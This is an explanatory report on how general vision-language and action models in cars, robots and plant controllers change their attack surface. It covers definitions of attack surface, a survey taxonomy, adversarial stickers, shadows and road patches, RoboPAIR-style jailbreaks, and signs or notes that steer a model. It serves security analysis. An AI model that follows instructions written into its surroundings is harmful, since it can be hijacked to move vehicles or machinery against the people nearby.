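# Does adding general reasoning models to narrow control systems widen the attack surface?

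## Narrow control systems and what a general model changes in them

A control system is the equipment and software that keeps a physical process running as its operators intend, such as a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees or a plant controller that stops a tank from overflowing. For decades, engineers assembled these systems from narrow components, each built or trained for one task. In the 2020s they began adding general models, also called foundation models, which are large, trained on broad data, and able to perform many tasks, usually by following instructions. The most familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots. A general model makes a machine more adaptable, but it also puts a component that responds to written language inside cars, robots and industrial plants. Security researchers have started asking whether that gives attackers more ways in.

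### The control loop

Nearly every automatic machine runs a loop. Sensors measure the world, software interprets the measurements, a planner picks an action, and a motor or valve carries it out. The sensors then measure the result and the loop repeats, many times a second in a car. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small error in perception can shift a decision, which shifts a movement, which changes what the sensors measure next, so a machine can gradually reach an unsafe state without any single part failing outright. The modules also rarely pass on estimates of their uncertainty to each other.

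Engineers usually divide the control loop into modules and fix the format of what each module passes to the next, a design called the modular pipeline. For example, a car's sign recogniser takes a camera image and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". The planner receives the label but not the image. The recogniser can make serious mistakes, but it can only output labels on its list. If somebody puts up a board with a hand-painted message about a closed bridge, the recogniser either mistakes it for a sign on the list or ignores it.

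The programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer common in factories and waterworks, is narrower still. It reads its inputs, runs a program that an engineer wrote, sets its outputs and starts over. The program might, for example, close a valve when a tank's level passes a limit. NIST, the US standards agency, classes such equipment as operational technology (OT), meaning programmable systems that interact with the physical environment. Being narrow doesn't make these systems secure. NIST publishes a guide to common OT threats and vulnerabilities, and people were attacking plant controllers long before anyone connected a language model to one.

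Narrowness makes a control system more predictable. In Ma and colleagues' history, the robots of the 1980s and 1990s followed fixed trajectories or painted lines. They could do little on their own, but engineers could design and validate them systematically. Engineers then added machine learning one subsystem at a time, mostly in perception, while still designing the overall structure by hand. In the 2010s researchers began training single policies that map sensor readings straight to actions. General models are the latest step, and the first that lets a machine accept a task nobody programmed, stated in ordinary words.

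### General models that see and act

Two kinds of general model are common in this field. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and text directly into movements or a driving path.

Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is an example of the second kind. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), the model takes video from several cameras, a record of the car's recent motion, and optional text (a command, navigation guidance or a question). In the largest version, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (numbers set during training) writes a causal explanation of the scene. A smaller part, with 2.3 billion parameters, then converts the large model's internal state into a path of 64 points, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. This part works in accelerations and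 curvatures, so a real car could follow the path.

The general model accepts less restricted input than the sign recogniser and has more direct control over the car. Its text input isn't limited to a fixed list, and its camera images may also contain writing. It outputs a path for the car, whereas the recogniser only output a label for another module to use. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, add that replacing hard-coded logic with a neural network brings failures that don't repeat reliably, which classical robotics did not have to deal with. They cite a finding that a robot may behave differently when a person says "grab the red ball off the table" instead of "pick up the red ball from the table", so its behaviour can change without an attack.

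### Four roles in the loop

How much this changes a given machine depends on the general model's role in it. In most current systems, the model has one of four roles (adviser, monitor, planner or replacement), although in a few it combines two.

A model used as an adviser gives information to a person, who then acts. Honeywell (2026) began selling one in March, the Experion Operations Assistant, which runs on the company's control system for process plants. It combines a site's history with live data and uses language models to warn control-room operators of trouble. In pilots with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies, the warnings came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have gone off. Honeywell does not say how often the assistant gave false warnings, which operators would probably also want to know.

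Some models used as advisers still affect how the machinery runs. The Industrial Copilot from Siemens (2025) drafts PLC code from an engineer's plain-language request, which the company estimates speeds up the writing by 60%. *Siemens Expands Generative AI-Powered Industrial Copilot* describes another version that explains the error codes of soldering machines to operators at a Siemens factory in Erlangen. Neither version is part of the control loop while the plant runs, but the code from the first one does control the plant once an engineer accepts it.

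A monitor checks a process and reports on it without controlling it. Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, walks around industrial sites taking pictures. Boston Dynamics' *AIVI-Learning Now Powered by Google Gemini Robotics* explains how Google's Gemini models now interpret those pictures to read gauges and fluid levels, count pallets and flag puddles on the floor. Google DeepMind (2026) traces the model's instrument-reading skill to this kind of inspection work. Boston Dynamics updates the models in the cloud, so a customer's monitor can change without the customer installing anything. A wrong gauge reading can't open a valve directly, but it may well lead someone to open one.

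A planner sets goals or waypoints and leaves the movement to conventional controllers. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the most careful example, in which Claude, Anthropic's general model, planned two drives of 210 and 246 metres for the rover in December 2025. The model used the same orbital images and slope data as human route planners to identify hazards such as boulder fields and produce a series of waypoints. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to the rover, whose own software did the driving.

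Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes connecting a Gemini model to Spot in place of the usual step-by-step program. The model could call only a few tools, which let it go somewhere, take a picture, identify an object, grasp it and put it down. Spot's existing software handled the walking and gripping. Restricting the model to these tools keeps the robot fairly predictable, but the model still chooses which object goes where. In the demonstration, the robot followed handwritten instructions on a whiteboard, so writing in the room served as its orders.

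In the last role, the general model replaces most of the pipeline. XPENG (2026), a Chinese carmaker, contrasts its VLA 2.0 driving system with a modular stack, saying that one model handles perception, reasoning and action and relies less on detailed maps and fixed rules. XPENG also removed a step common in earlier VLAs, in which the model turns the scene into language before choosing a movement. The system still uses some language, since XPENG (2026) said in June that the model processes video, human commands and vehicle motion together.

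Waymo's robotaxi system falls somewhere between planner and replacement. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a fast component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a driving VLM trained using Gemini. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path, so the VLM alone doesn't determine the path. A separate onboard layer then makes the final check on it.

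### Why engineers want generality

The main argument is about rare situations. Ordinary traffic makes up most of the miles driven, but the rest contains a huge number of odd events, each too uncommon for anyone to write a rule for it or gather enough examples. Driving engineers call these events the "long tail". *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human at the wheel through December 2025. An event that happens once in ten million miles would have come up about 17 times in that distance. That is not many examples to train a recogniser on, and there are a great many such events.

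Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. The lanes around it may be physically clear, so a pipeline that checks only for drivable space would drive past it. A broadly trained model's data probably includes burning vehicles, and Waymo says its VLM can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports a similar argument from NVIDIA at Alpamayo's launch, that designs that separate perception from planning can struggle when something unusual turns up. As the sign recogniser shows, this is because the planner never receives anything that perception has no label for.

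The other motive for adding a general model is to save labour. The Boston Dynamics engineers found that describing a task in English took far less time than programming each step, even though they had to learn how much detail to include. For example, the instruction "take a picture" did not work until they explained which of the robot's cameras suits which job.

Simulation offers another way to handle the long tail. Waymo (2026) also generates rare scenes so that its driving software encounters them virtually before it meets them on a public road, though the company acknowledged in 2025 that no amount of simulation can reproduce the full range of real driverless experience. All of these arguments come from firms with something to sell. The core of the case for generality still seems right, to the extent that a fixed list cannot include situations nobody anticipated. But one good example doesn't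 show how often a general model would respond sensibly to a burning car.

### What is in use in late 2026

Cars are furthest along in adopting general models. XPENG says its VLA 2.0 was in mass production by June, but the system still needs supervision, and the human driver is responsible. Volkswagen is its first outside customer, in China, and XPENG plans global deliveries for 2027. In March, XPENG was still testing its robotaxi on public roads, with trial operations due later in the year.

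Waymo already carries passengers without a human driver. Its largest models are too big to run in a car, so the company trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour, a process called distillation. Waymo says the onboard system mirrors the structure of the large one, but it does not say how much of the large model's ability to handle language the smaller one keeps. That could make quite a difference to an attacker. It is also unclear how much of this ability distilled versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo will keep. The published versions are cloud models for training and testing other models, and NVIDIA expects the first production cars with distilled versions around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

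Calling a car "AI-driven" gives little indication of whether a general model helps drive it. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is opening early access to its MB.Drive Assist Pro system in selected California cities in December 2026. NVIDIA, which supplies the software, describes an end-to-end AI stack with a classical safety stack running in parallel. End-to-end means that learned models handle every step from sensor data to driving, not that the car takes instructions in text, and NVIDIA's announcement mentions neither text input nor Alpamayo. Waymo's newest vehicles do have a general model, a Gemini assistant that passengers can talk to, but Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) states that it operates entirely independently of the driving system.

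The Gemini-based inspection service for Spot is a product that has been live for enrolled customers since April 2026, while Boston Dynamics calls the whiteboard demonstration an experimental step. XPENG plans to mass-produce its humanoid robot by the end of 2026 and use it as a shop guide from early 2027. The Mars drives were also a demonstration, though a mistake there would have been unusually expensive. In an informal test, three researchers had general language models drive a rented Toyota Corolla around a cone course in a parking lot. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* (Walford, 2026) reports that the car moved in short lurches.

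Drones are the category with the fewest examples. Ma and colleagues place drones with learned navigation in the stage before general models. XPENG says it is applying the architecture behind VLA 2.0 to modular flying vehicles but gives no delivery date for them. The drone results in the security literature are best read as findings about research systems.

### Accidents and adversaries

The long-tail argument concerns safety. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the common engineering definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. In practice, safety engineers spend most of their effort on accidents, from causes such as worn parts, fog or a case the designer overlooked. Security concerns an adversary who wants the system to fail and can choose when and how to try. Some engineers include sabotage in safety too, since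 the injuries are the same. The distinction is useful here because evidence about one transfers poorly to the other.

A car that misreads one sign in a million may be acceptably safe, but the rate is a poor measure of security. An attacker who finds a sign that the car misreads can put it wherever it will do harm, and the one-in-a-million rate no longer applies there. Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. This is strong evidence of how its cars perform in the traffic they have encountered, but very weak evidence of how they would perform in traffic arranged by an attacker.

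Research on language models in robots had the same gap for years. Huang and colleagues found that earlier surveys mostly treated safety as reliability (whether the robot finished the task and avoided collisions) and left out adversaries who attack the reasoning itself.

Safety and security can also conflict. A car that can interpret a hand-painted "bridge out" sign is safer when the bridge is out, but the same ability lets anyone who can paint a sign send a message to the car's planner. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can feed something into it and so affect what it does. Whether the ability to read signs enlarges that surface depends partly on how one counts, because the message enters through a camera the car already had.

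## What counts as a wider attack surface

Security researchers share no definition of "attack surface" that would settle whether a car has a wider one once it gains a general model and can read the painted "bridge out" board. In *Attack Surface Definitions*, Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018) reviewed 644 works that use the phrase and found that 71% neither defined it nor cited a definition. The definitions they found fall into six groups that differ on basic points. In one group, the attack surface consists of the weaknesses an outsider can reach, so a system without weaknesses has no attack surface, however many outsiders can send it data.

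NIST's glossary entry for *attack surface* is closer to ordinary usage. It covers the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. A literal reading seems inadequate because it ignores what can now come in through the car's camera. The camera is one such point before and after the change, so on that reading the surface hasn't grown.

### Ways in, weighted by damage and effort

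Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced "attack surface" as a security term in 2003. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, published the same year, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs. Their ranking of seven versions of Windows roughly matched the versions' reputations for security. However, the method needed an expert to decide which features to count and how much each mattered.

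Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System’s Attack Surface*, put the idea on a more systematic footing. In their model a surface has three parts:

- entry and exit points, the pieces of code that receive data from outside or send it out
- channels, the connections an outsider can use, such as a network socket
- untrusted data items, such as files, which persist and which both the system and an outsider can use.

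An attacker can reach the system indirectly, by writing to a file it reads later or putting a painted board where its camera will see it. If one piece of code receives outside data and passes it to another, both count as entry points. By that standard, the planner in an older self-driving car was already an entry point, since the label it received came from a camera image.

*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) points out that simply counting these resources would be misleading, because some are far more useful to an attacker than others. The measure therefore weights each resource by its damage potential divided by the effort of using it. Damage potential depends on things like the privileges of the code, and effort is the work of getting the access rights the resource requires. A function that runs with full administrator privileges and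 accepts calls from anyone gets a high weight, and a minor function behind a login gets a low one. Adding up the weights gives one total for each of the three parts.

Research on AI agents uses a similar approach. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) counts the risky tools an agent can see at each step, then weights them by seriousness, because a plain count gives transferring money the same weight as editing a calendar event.

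In Manadhata and Wing's weighting, a file has more damage potential than an entry in the Windows registry (a store of settings) because a file can contain executable code. By analogy, a camera image of the painted board is like the registry entry if the system can only turn it into a label from a fixed list, and more like the file if a general model might follow its text. Adding the general model therefore raises the camera's weight, though the camera is the same resource. In their terms, the two cars could have the same attack surface, but the measurement would be larger for the car that reads text.

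There is some evidence that the measure tracks real security. Most of the security patches that Manadhata and Wing examined in open-source programs such as Firefox reduced it, and a few well-known worms failed to affect versions of Windows with reduced surfaces. But it fits this problem imperfectly because it excludes the attacker's skill by design. Its definition of "effort" therefore doesn't distinguish designing a pattern that fools a recogniser, which takes expertise, from painting a sentence on a board.

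The measure also adds up weights, which can hide a single very dangerous entry point. In Manadhata and Wing's example, one system has 1,000 entry points of weight 1 and another has a single entry point of weight 999. The first has the larger measurement, though it is intuitively more secure. Manadhata and Wing avoid the problem by comparing only similar systems, such as two versions of the same program. A sign recogniser and a VLA may not be similar enough to compare this way.

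### The first boundary an attacker crosses

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues at Wuhan University, 2026) defines an attack surface for robots and vehicles with general models as the first trust boundary an attacker compromises. This is the earliest point at which the attacker can directly corrupt information the system relies on. The paper records the technique, the path through the system and the final effect separately.

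Suppose an attacker tampers with a robot's training data so that the robot misbehaves whenever it sees a certain object. The trigger arrives through the camera, but the attack surface is the training data, because that is where the attacker first got in. If the robot then drops a box on somebody's foot, that is an effect of the attack and doesn't make the gripper an attack surface.

Liu and colleagues identified twelve surfaces in five layers. They also collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences published up to 15 August 2026 and noted which surfaces each involves.

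| Layer | Attack surface | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and supply chain | Training data, model files and third-party components | 16 | 12 |
| External information | The user's instructions | 15 | 8 |
| External information | Context and memory, including retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |
| External information | Signs, screens, labels and other meaningful things in the scene | 10 | 5 |
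| External information | Perception: raw images, sound and other sensor signals | 29 | 20 |
| External information | The system's record of the world, such as its own position | 4 | 8 |
| Cognition and decision | Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Cognition and decision | Goals and plans | 17 | 22 |
| Cognition and decision | Action interfaces, such as code, tool calls and movement commands | 29 | 46 |
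| Infrastructure and collaboration | Internal messaging, networks and cloud services | 6 | 2 |
| Infrastructure and collaboration | Communication between machines | 4 | 4 |
| Physical execution | Control of movement, stopping and availability | 5 | 18 |

The painted board belongs with the signs and screens because the camera reads it correctly. A sticker that distorts the image belongs with perception, even though both enter through the same lens. This definition therefore treats them as two entry points, whereas a literal reading of NIST's definition would treat them as one. Narrow components also had some signs-and-screens surface, since anyone could put up a convincing fake stop sign and a recogniser would correctly report it. But the recogniser's exposure was limited to what its list of labels covered, whereas a general model exposes the system to anything a person can write.

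Perception and action interfaces each appear in 29 of the 58 attack records, but these counts don't show how many attacks enter through each surface. Most records carry several labels, and the labels include surfaces that an attack passes through or ends at. The counts in the table add up to 149, or about 2.6 labels per record. For example, the survey lists RoboPAIR, an automated method for getting robots controlled by language models to carry out harmful instructions, under both action interfaces and user instructions, although it enters through the instructions.

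Liu and colleagues also warn that paper counts measure how much attention researchers give a surface, not how dangerous it is in use. They attribute the two peaks partly to the popularity of VLA research and to how easy it is to build numerical tests for images and movements. Only two attack records involve context and memory, but that surface may well become important as robots start to keep long-term memories. More fundamentally, the survey covers too few systems without a general model to provide a baseline, so even a perfect count of these attacks couldn't show whether adding general models made machines easier to attack.

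Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, draw the boundaries differently, sorting 96 papers into four layers: the model, the robot's machinery, its supporting services, and governance. They conclude that robots with general models inherit the risks of older robots and add new ones. This conclusion covers which threats exist but not how often any of them would succeed.

### From surface to harm

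Arguments about general models often conflate attack surface, vulnerability, attack success rate and expected harm, even though one can rise while another falls. Consider a delivery robot that can read notes taped to a door. The door is part of its attack surface because an outsider can put text there for the robot to read. If the robot tends to treat such a note as an order, that tendency is a vulnerability, which NIST's *vulnerability* entry describes as a weakness that a threat could exploit. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot goes where the note directs it. Expected harm depends on that rate, how often people try, and how much damage a diverted robot does.

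Manadhata and Wing stress that a large attack surface doesn't imply many vulnerabilities. A robot that reads every note in the building has a large surface, but if it never takes orders from the notes, it has no weakness in this respect. A robot with only one input can still have a serious flaw in how it handles that input.

Attack success rates also need careful reading, because studies define success differently. Liu and colleagues recommend separately reporting how often the robot's plan meets the attacker's goal and how often the physical outcome does. The two figures can differ a lot, since an arm may be unable to reach the object or a collision limit may stop it. Huang and colleagues note that many older tricks for misleading chatbots fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions the robot doesn't have. Counting every failure to refuse as a successful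 attack would therefore overstate the physical danger.

It also matters whether the attacker gets a chosen result or just a malfunction. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey published in October, describes a benchmark in which most of the attacks on VLAs caused failures the attacker hadn't aimed for or made the robot freeze. Freezing is mostly a nuisance for a robot arm sorting packages, but for a car in the fast lane of a motorway it may be as bad as a wrong turn.

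Expected harm is the closest of the four to what engineers mean by risk. Most of the definitions in NIST's *risk* entry combine how likely an event is with how bad it would be. One adds that likelihood depends on how easy a weakness is to exploit and how often people are currently attacking it. Car makers use the same division in the methods that *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes. Analysts rate the feasibility of each attack path separately from its impact, which ranges from negligible to severe.

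Multiplying each resource's weight in Manadhata and Wing's measure by the probability that an attack through that resource succeeds gives an estimate of risk. They set every probability to 1 because nobody can reliably predict software defects, and code with no known flaw today may turn out to have one tomorrow. This is a reasonable precaution for ordinary software. In a comparison between narrow components and general models, however, it assumes that both are equally easy to fool, when the dispute is over whether the general model is harder to fool.

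### Replacing a component or adding one

Manadhata and Wing call one attack surface larger than another only if it contains everything in the other and something more. They prove that if a new version of a system only adds resources, it has more potential attacks than the old one, other things being equal. Adding a language-model assistant to a plant's control room roughly fits this description, because the old controllers stay in place and the assistant brings its own data feeds. We can therefore conclude, without measuring anything, that the control room's attack surface has grown.

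This proof doesn't cover replacement. When a VLA replaces a sign recogniser and the modules behind it, the old entry points disappear and new ones appear, so neither surface contains the other. The number of entry points might fall, since one model does the work of several modules, but each may matter more. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey from April 2026, observes that in such a model a disturbance in any kind of input can propagate into physical action. Comparing the two systems requires weighting their entry points or, better, testing how often attacks on each system succeed.

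An addition that enlarges the attack surface can still lower the risk, depending on how the system combines the old and new components. Suppose a car keeps its sign recogniser and gains a VLM that also looks for stop signs, and the car brakes only if both report one. An attacker who wants the car to brake for no reason now has to fool both. To use invented figures, an attack that fools the recogniser 50% of the time and the VLM 8% of the time would fool both 4% of the time if their errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, since both components look at the same street, so the true figure could be anywhere up to 8%.

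If both components must detect a stop sign before the car brakes, an attacker can make the car run a real stop sign by hiding it from either one. If either component can trigger the brakes alone, the attacker has to hide the sign from both, but can cause a needless stop by fooling just one. Which arrangement is safer depends on which mistake does more damage, so counting components can't determine it.

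The answer also depends on which system the claim is about. The Gemini assistant in Waymo's newest vehicles adds to the attack surface of the vehicle as a whole. As long as it stays separate from the driving system, as Google says it is, it adds nothing to that system's attack surface. For similar reasons, Liu and colleagues insist that a type of model is not itself an attack surface. A VLA's exposure depends on what inputs it receives, who can influence them, and what it is allowed to do.

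### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how attack surface and risk can diverge. Suppose that over some period attackers try 10 times to fool a car's narrow sign recogniser with misleading patterns, and 5 of those attempts hijack it. Nobody tries to attack it with text, because it can't read sentences.

The manufacturer then replaces the recogniser with a general model, and the same 10 pattern attempts now succeed only 8% of the time. But the new model also reads text, and writing a message is easy, so attackers make another 20 attempts with text. The outcome depends on how often the model follows the text's instructions.

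| System | Pattern attacks | Text attacks | Expected hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow recogniser | 10 at 50% = 5.0 | None | 5.0 |
| General model that often follows the text | 10 at 8% = 0.8 | 20 at 27% = 5.4 | 6.2 |
| General model that rarely follows the text | 10 at 8% = 0.8 | 20 at 5% = 1.0 | 1.8 |

The attack surface grew by the same amount in both cases. If every hijack does equal damage, risk rose by about a quarter in one case and fell by almost two thirds in the other. Risk would stay the same at a text success rate of 21%, where the expected number of hijacks is again 5. Setting every success rate to 100%, in the spirit of Manadhata and Wing's precaution, would give 10 hijacks before the change and 30 after it in both cases, so the two models would no longer differ.

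The result also depends on the number of attempts. At a success rate of 27%, it takes at least 16 text attacks to make the new system worse than the old one. With only 10, the total would be 3.5, an improvement. So for the pessimistic case to hold, the model must sometimes follow text, and text must also attract many additional attacks. That is plausible because writing a message takes little skill, but a laboratory success rate can't establish it.

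Differences in severity can reverse the comparison. A pattern may only make the car miss a sign, while a written message might let the attacker choose where the car goes. In the optimistic case, the new system would still be riskier if the average text hijack did more than 4.2 times as much damage as a pattern hijack.

### The argument under test

Many publications state the growth of the attack surface as a general fact. Huang and colleagues cite a growing body of research showing that language models expand a robot's attack surface. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) goes further and describes AI agents as systems in which any expansion of capability directly increases the attack surface. Readers may easily take such statements to mean that the machines have become less secure, but that conclusion needs a longer argument:

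1. The general model accepts kinds of input that the old component could not.
2. Outsiders can write to those inputs.
3. What they write can change what the machine physically does.
4. No gain in security elsewhere offsets this.

Premises 1 and 2 concern the attack surface, and premises 3 and 4 concern risk. Someone can accept that the surface has grown and still reject the conclusion.

The easiest part to accept is that general models take new kinds of input, since a sign recogniser can't process a sentence. This still needs checking for each product, because the distilled models that run in cars may have lost some of their ability to handle language.

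Whether outsiders can write to those inputs depends on where the machine works. Anyone can put up a sign beside a road, but far fewer people can add an entry to a refinery's maintenance log. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, defines an attack surface as an interface through which an adversary can influence the agent, given a stated assumption about the adversary's access. A claim that the surface is wider is incomplete without that assumption.

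The claim about physical action is strongest when the general model controls movement directly. If the model only advises an operator, the attacker's text has to mislead the operator as well as the model. If it plans by calling a few tools, as Spot did in the whiteboard demonstration, the attacker can make it do only what those tools allow.

The hardest claim to test is that nothing offsets the new exposure. Testing it means running both the older attacks and the new ones against the old and new systems, on the same tasks, and recording the physical outcome each time. Liu and colleagues call for part of this, a shared benchmark that would test misleading text, sensor attacks and corrupted memory on one set of tasks. They argue that without it researchers can't meaningfully compare the risks of different attack surfaces. To test the full argument, the benchmark would also have to include the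 narrow components that general models are replacing.

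## Whether general models resist the older attacks better

A general model could make up for its exposure to attacks through text by resisting the attacks that already work on narrow components. Researchers had found many ways to fool narrow perception systems before anyone put a language model in a car, and none of them depended on the car understanding language.

### What attackers could already do

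Most of these attacks are adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model misreads them. Stickers or a shadow on a stop sign can make a recogniser miss the sign or mistake it for a different one. Patches on the road can mislead lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. A pattern painted on a car can hide it from software that detects other vehicles.

In research settings these attacks work very well. *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) lists published success rates of about 90% for shadows on a German traffic-sign dataset and more than 97% for both road patches and vehicle camouflage. The usual defences don't help much. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, raised one sign network's accuracy under the shadow attack from about 2% to 26%.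 Five ways of cleaning up the camera image left a lane-centring system at about 3%.

Attackers can also target the sensors. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on spoofing (feeding in false signals) and jamming attacks on sensors including cameras, lidar and radar. These attacks corrupt the measurements before any model receives them, so a better model can help only if it detects that the measurements don't fit the rest of the scene.

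*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, in which altered signs consistently fooled one car in real driving conditions.

### Tests on commercial cars

A result from one car may not hold for others. Wang and colleagues tested four recent car models from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States, and presented the work at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs from a recogniser. Carmakers keep their recognition models secret, so the researchers prepared each attack separately on two publicly available ones, hoping it would also work on the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits and one both, which gave 30 combinations of attack and target. They ran each combination three times, at 5 miles per hour in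 a sunny rooftop car park.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks carried over to unfamiliar models. The other two combinations worked every time, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. One of them used a method that had carried over only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. The overall rate therefore understates the risk from an attacker who knows which car is vulnerable.

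Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains much of the low rate. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past it. When the researchers showed these cars a sign for one to three seconds and then removed it, the cars still reacted up to a minute later as if it were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to prevent detection throughout the approach, while a fake sign only has to be detected once.

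The effect on success rates can be large. Suppose a car's approach has *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack works in each stretch with probability *x*, independently of the others. A hiding attack then succeeds with probability *x*<sup>*m*</sup> and a fake sign with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>*m*</sup>. With five stretches and an *x* of 50%, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and a fake sign about 97%. Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to the three hiding attacks, using measurements on the models the attacks were made for. Average success rates fell from 48%–87% to 5%–45%.

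Memory can't fully explain the road results, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks it faced, and the car that failed to detect stop signs under attack had it. Differences between the cars' recognition models probably matter at least as much. The road test also covered only hiding attacks, which memory makes harder, so the same cars may do worse against fake signs.

These results make it difficult to claim that general models are an improvement. Researchers usually compare them with academic networks, and the narrow systems in cars on sale may be considerably harder to fool than those networks.

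### The Clemson and Munich comparison

The strongest evidence for general models comes from MohajerAnsari and colleagues. They fine-tuned (further trained) six VLMs, the largest with 13 billion parameters, for three tasks: naming a German traffic sign, choosing whether to steer left, right or straight on in a simulated road scene, and reporting whether a simulated scene contained a car and where. For each task they also trained a conventional network on the same data. They then tested all the models on attacked images of a kind none had seen in training.

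| Task | Attack | Network's accuracy, before and under attack | Network's loss (points) | VLMs' average loss (points) | Range across the six VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign recognition | Shadows | 94.9% to 55.8% | 39.1 | 12.7 | 8.6 to 15.8 |
| Lane centring | Road patches | 90.9% to 50.5% | 40.4 | 7.8 | 0.3 to 14.3 |
| Vehicle detection | Camouflage | 97.0% to 62.3% | 34.7 | 5.4 | 0.1 to 7.1 |

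The VLM columns show results for models fine-tuned on one task each. Under attack, every VLM scored about 18 points or more above the conventional network on every task. The advantage was largest in lane centring and smallest in sign recognition, where a general model's ability to read might seem most useful.

The abstract of the 2025 version puts the networks' losses at 33% to 46%, a range that mixes accuracy with other measures, and the 2026 revision widens it to between 33 and 74 points. The abstract gives an average loss of less than 8% for the VLMs, but the results tables give 8.7 points for models fine-tuned on one task and, in the revision, 8.3 for models that handle all three.

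The difference may come from the accuracy reported for NVILA, the strongest of the six, on attacked signs. The paper's introduction lists it as 98%, but the results table lists it as 86%. With the higher figure, the single-task models lose an average of 7.98 points, just under the abstract's 8. The lower figure is probably right, though, because the table's other measures for NVILA on this test are all between 86% and 90%. With either figure, the VLMs lose far less than the networks.

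Speed is a more practical problem. The target for perception systems in cars is typically a response in under 100 milliseconds. LLaVA-7B, a VLM from 2023, took 851 milliseconds on an NVIDIA A100, a chip for data centres, and a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 24 metres in that time. NVILA, released in late 2024, took 80 milliseconds on the same kind of chip. That meets the target, but on hardware that draws more power than most cars can spare. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and usually time, slowed LLaVA-7B to 2.2 seconds at one setting and 11.7 seconds at another.

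MohajerAnsari and colleagues therefore discuss smaller models and lower image resolutions, and propose running a VLM in parallel with the existing perception system. Newer models are probably faster, but a carmaker that shrinks a model to fit a car would have to repeat the robustness tests, because these results don't show that the smaller version would resist attacks equally well.

The study also made little use of the models' generality. The models that resisted the attacks were general models that the researchers had first fine-tuned for narrow tasks. Before fine-tuning, the six VLMs named 1% to 31% of the signs correctly and chose the right steering direction 21% to 51% of the time, while guessing among the three directions would be right about a third of the time.

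### Attacks made for a different kind of model

The shadow, road-patch and camouflage methods come from research on conventional networks, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues report no attempt to redesign them against the VLMs. This is a serious gap, because an attack pattern usually exploits the quirks of the models it was designed to fool.

Security researchers deal with this with adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. The paper argues that a strong defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, so anyone proposing a defence should at least try an adaptive attack on it.

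The history of the field supports this rule. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be wrong. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documented new attacks on thirteen published defences, each designed around a suspected weakness in that defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that another promising idea did not deliver high robustness, and warned that off-the-shelf tests can't be relied on to reveal such failures. It also cautioned that adaptive tests can contain bugs, and that researchers have dismissed some ideas that later turned out to work.

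The claim that a fine-tuned VLM resists attacks needs the same kind of test as the claim that a defence does, even though nobody built the VLM to stop attacks.

The Clemson and Munich paper lists earlier results in which the three attacks reduced conventional models' accuracy to about 2%. In MohajerAnsari and colleagues' own tests, conventional networks kept an accuracy of 51% to 62%. The comparison is rough because the data and tests differ, but it suggests that an attack can become much less effective when it is used on a different narrow network. A VLM differs even more from the original targets, and some of its advantage may come from that difference.

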